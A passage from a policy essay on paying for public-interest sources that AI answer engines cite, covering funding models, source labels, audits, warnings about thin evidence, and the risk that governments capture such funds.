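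Regulators would struggle to run this design because the intermediary has to know how original each creator's work is, how much effort went into it and what it is worth. Dai and colleagues call it a benchmark, not a finished policy. They leave open whether creators would have to join and how to set prices once AI companies become the main buyers of new writing. The model covers text that companies buy for training, so it doesn't directly apply to pages that answer engines retrieve.

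Even a perfect version of this proposal would not pay for the hydrologist's pages. Her work is fully original, but the intermediary can pay her only out of what that work is worth to the AI company. A warning that persuades a family to move before a flood is worth almost nothing to the company, although it is worth a great deal to the family.

### Duties on engines

Legislators could also require engines to show who funds the sources they cite. YouTube has labelled videos from government-funded broadcasters since 2018, so the idea is practical. But crude labels can do harm. In 2023 Twitter labelled the American public broadcaster NPR "state-affiliated media", a term it had used for Russian and Chinese state outlets, and NPR stopped posting there. A useful label would appear in the answer itself and show who funds the source and whether the funder controls its editors. Labels would still not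 cover text the model generates from its training data without citing a source.

To check an answer engine, independent auditors would need its answers and a record of its searches, the pages it retrieved and the pages it cited. They could then see whether the engine missed a reliable page or found it and left it out. Al Kalbani and colleagues had a similar problem with incomplete records when they tested Gemini, whose output counted 35 articles as passing its screening but named only 16, so nobody could check the other 19. They concluded that future tests should require a complete list from every tool. Huang and colleagues also propose transparency rules like those for recommendation systems.

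The European Union has the most developed version of such rules. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest search engines, including Google Search and Bing, to pay for a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. A standalone chatbot has these duties only if the European Commission designates it as a very large service.

The case for warnings about thin evidence rests partly on how engines write. Huang and colleagues counted tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" in answers to the same 11,000 questions. These made up 2.5% of the words when OpenAI's model answered from memory, 1.5% when it searched, and 1.0% in AI Overviews. Words expressing certainty fell less sharply. The model may have needed less caution once it had found a source, and the researchers did not measure whether the confident answers were wrong. But with fewer tentative words, readers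 are less likely to notice when an answer rests on a single doubtful page.

An engine could count the independent sources behind a claim and warn the reader when it finds only one. But the hydrologist's pages would trigger the same warning as Germain's hot-dog article. It would be better for the engine to tell the reader who the only source is, for example a researcher who has measured the river since 2009 or a ministry fighting a war there, and let the reader judge. The engine would also have to recognise copies, or it would count a network that republishes one story on 150 sites as 150 sources.

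| Proposal | Who pays | Yearly sum | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Mostly small donors | About $208 million | Running |
| Paid bulk access to Wikipedia | Large users, including AI companies | $8.3 million in 2024–25 | Running, voluntary |
| Free archive of publicly funded medical research | US government | Part of a larger budget | Running |
| National data library | British government | Not comparable | In development |
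| Pages that fill data voids | Governments or foundations | $10 million in the example | Proposal |
| Collective bargaining | AI companies | Depends on the deals | Some national schemes for news |
| Levy for public-interest media | AI companies | About $20 million in the example | Proposal; Britain taxes digital services for general revenue |
| Regulated content intermediary | AI companies | Unknown | Theory |
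| Funding labels in answers | Engine companies | Unknown | Proposal, with precedents on video sites |
| Independent audits | Engine companies | Unknown | EU law for the largest search engines |
| Warnings about thin evidence | Engine companies | Unknown | Proposal |

### Can a government pay without choosing the answers?

The main objection to public funding is that it gives governments another way to shape what people learn. Israel's contract with Piro also used public money to publish free pages, as do China's scripted newspapers. A minister who controls a fund for filling data voids could decide that the government's critics are spreading doubtful claims.

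The best available test of whether public funding biases chatbots toward governments is the comparison of 37 countries by Waight and colleagues. In that comparison, chatbots favored governments only where the press was less free. If public funding alone caused the bias, it should also appear in countries such as Norway, which pays for a large public broadcaster. The finding is only a correlation, but it suggests that control over journalists matters more than who pays them.

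Stiglitz makes a similar argument in the Ethosfera interview. He says Britain and Sweden have set up institutions that protect public media from politicians, and that people there respect public media more than private outlets, whose owners often want influence. His interviewer raised Spain, where government advertising can make up 16% of a media company's revenue. Stiglitz replied that officials can steer advertising to their friends, so he prefers direct support with rules on independence and quality. He also suggests funding more than one public broadcaster and, as Scandinavian countries often do, a second newspaper in some towns.

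A determined government can quickly undo a source's legal independence. American law barred officials from interfering in the journalism of Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster, yet the database that Li and colleagues used has classed it as state-controlled since 2025. Official statistics are vulnerable too. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report. The bureau's figures may still be sound, but people now have more reason to doubt them, and an answer engine can't resolve that doubt by quoting them.

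Multi-year budgets are meant to stop governments from punishing broadcasters for their reporting. Congress funded America's public broadcasters two years in advance for this reason, but in July 2025 it took back $1.1 billion it had already approved, and the corporation that distributed the money shut down. Advance funding protects a broadcaster from a minister acting alone, but a legislature can still revoke it.

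Having many funders seems to be the best protection for a source, because no single funder can close it. Wikimedia Deutschland, the German association that supports Wikipedia, gets most of its money from 575,403 individual supporters and passed €10.7 million to the Wikimedia Foundation in the United States in one year. Wikimedia Enterprise brings in 4% of the foundation's revenue, so its customers have little leverage. If falling donations raised that share to 40%, 13 companies could threaten Wikipedia's survival, which would be as concerning as a government grant. But small donors are hard to find for a statistics office or a set of river measurements, so this protection suits famous institutions best.

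Governments have the most direct control when they run the answer service themselves. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), five experts spent about eight weeks reviewing AI answers meant for a public service, some drawn from a collection of sources the institution controlled and others from the open web. The study describes the choice between them as a trade-off between coverage and trust. Whoever picks the collection also decides what the service's answers can't include, so the list of sources should be public and someone outside the government should be able to challenge it.

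The safeguards work best in countries with independent courts and a free press, where the risk is smallest. Where a government already controls the newspapers, a fund for public-interest sources would probably pay for more government-controlled text. Foreign foundations or exiled journalists could supply alternatives in the country's languages, though the government would call this foreign influence, sometimes correctly.

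### Whom the money would help

A fund that paid 1,000 independent researchers the hydrologist's full yearly cost of $11,800 would spend $11.8 million, less than three of the $4.5 million monthly payments on Clock Tower X's schedule. Of that, $2 million would cover cash expenses, and the rest would pay people for time they now give away. A medium-sized country or a large foundation could afford this, and it would produce 6,000 pages by people who know their subjects.

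The fund could not compete on volume. The Hanover Institute would publish about 5,000 reports a year at the pace of its first nine days. If Israel paid $100,000 for every two months of that work, or $600,000 a year, each report would cost about $120. The researchers' pages would cost nearly $2,000 each. On a heavily covered subject such as Gaza, 6,000 more pages would make little difference to the answers, regardless of who paid for them.

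Funding would make the most difference to people who ask questions that few others ask, such as those about a river, a rare disease or a local hospital. The researchers who answer them would no longer have to choose between this work and paid work. The same money would probably have an even larger effect in languages with little text online, where a few thousand pages are a noticeable share of the total.

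A fund could not properly pay for Dustin Lloyd's campaign page, but it could pay for a voter guide that asked every candidate the same questions. The guide would have put his policy on small businesses next to his opponent's, where an engine could find it, even if he never noticed it was missing. Newspapers would gain more from a levy or joint bargaining, since their costs are too large for grants of this size. A new company trying to get into a list of recommended products would gain nothing, because no public fund has a reason to put it there.
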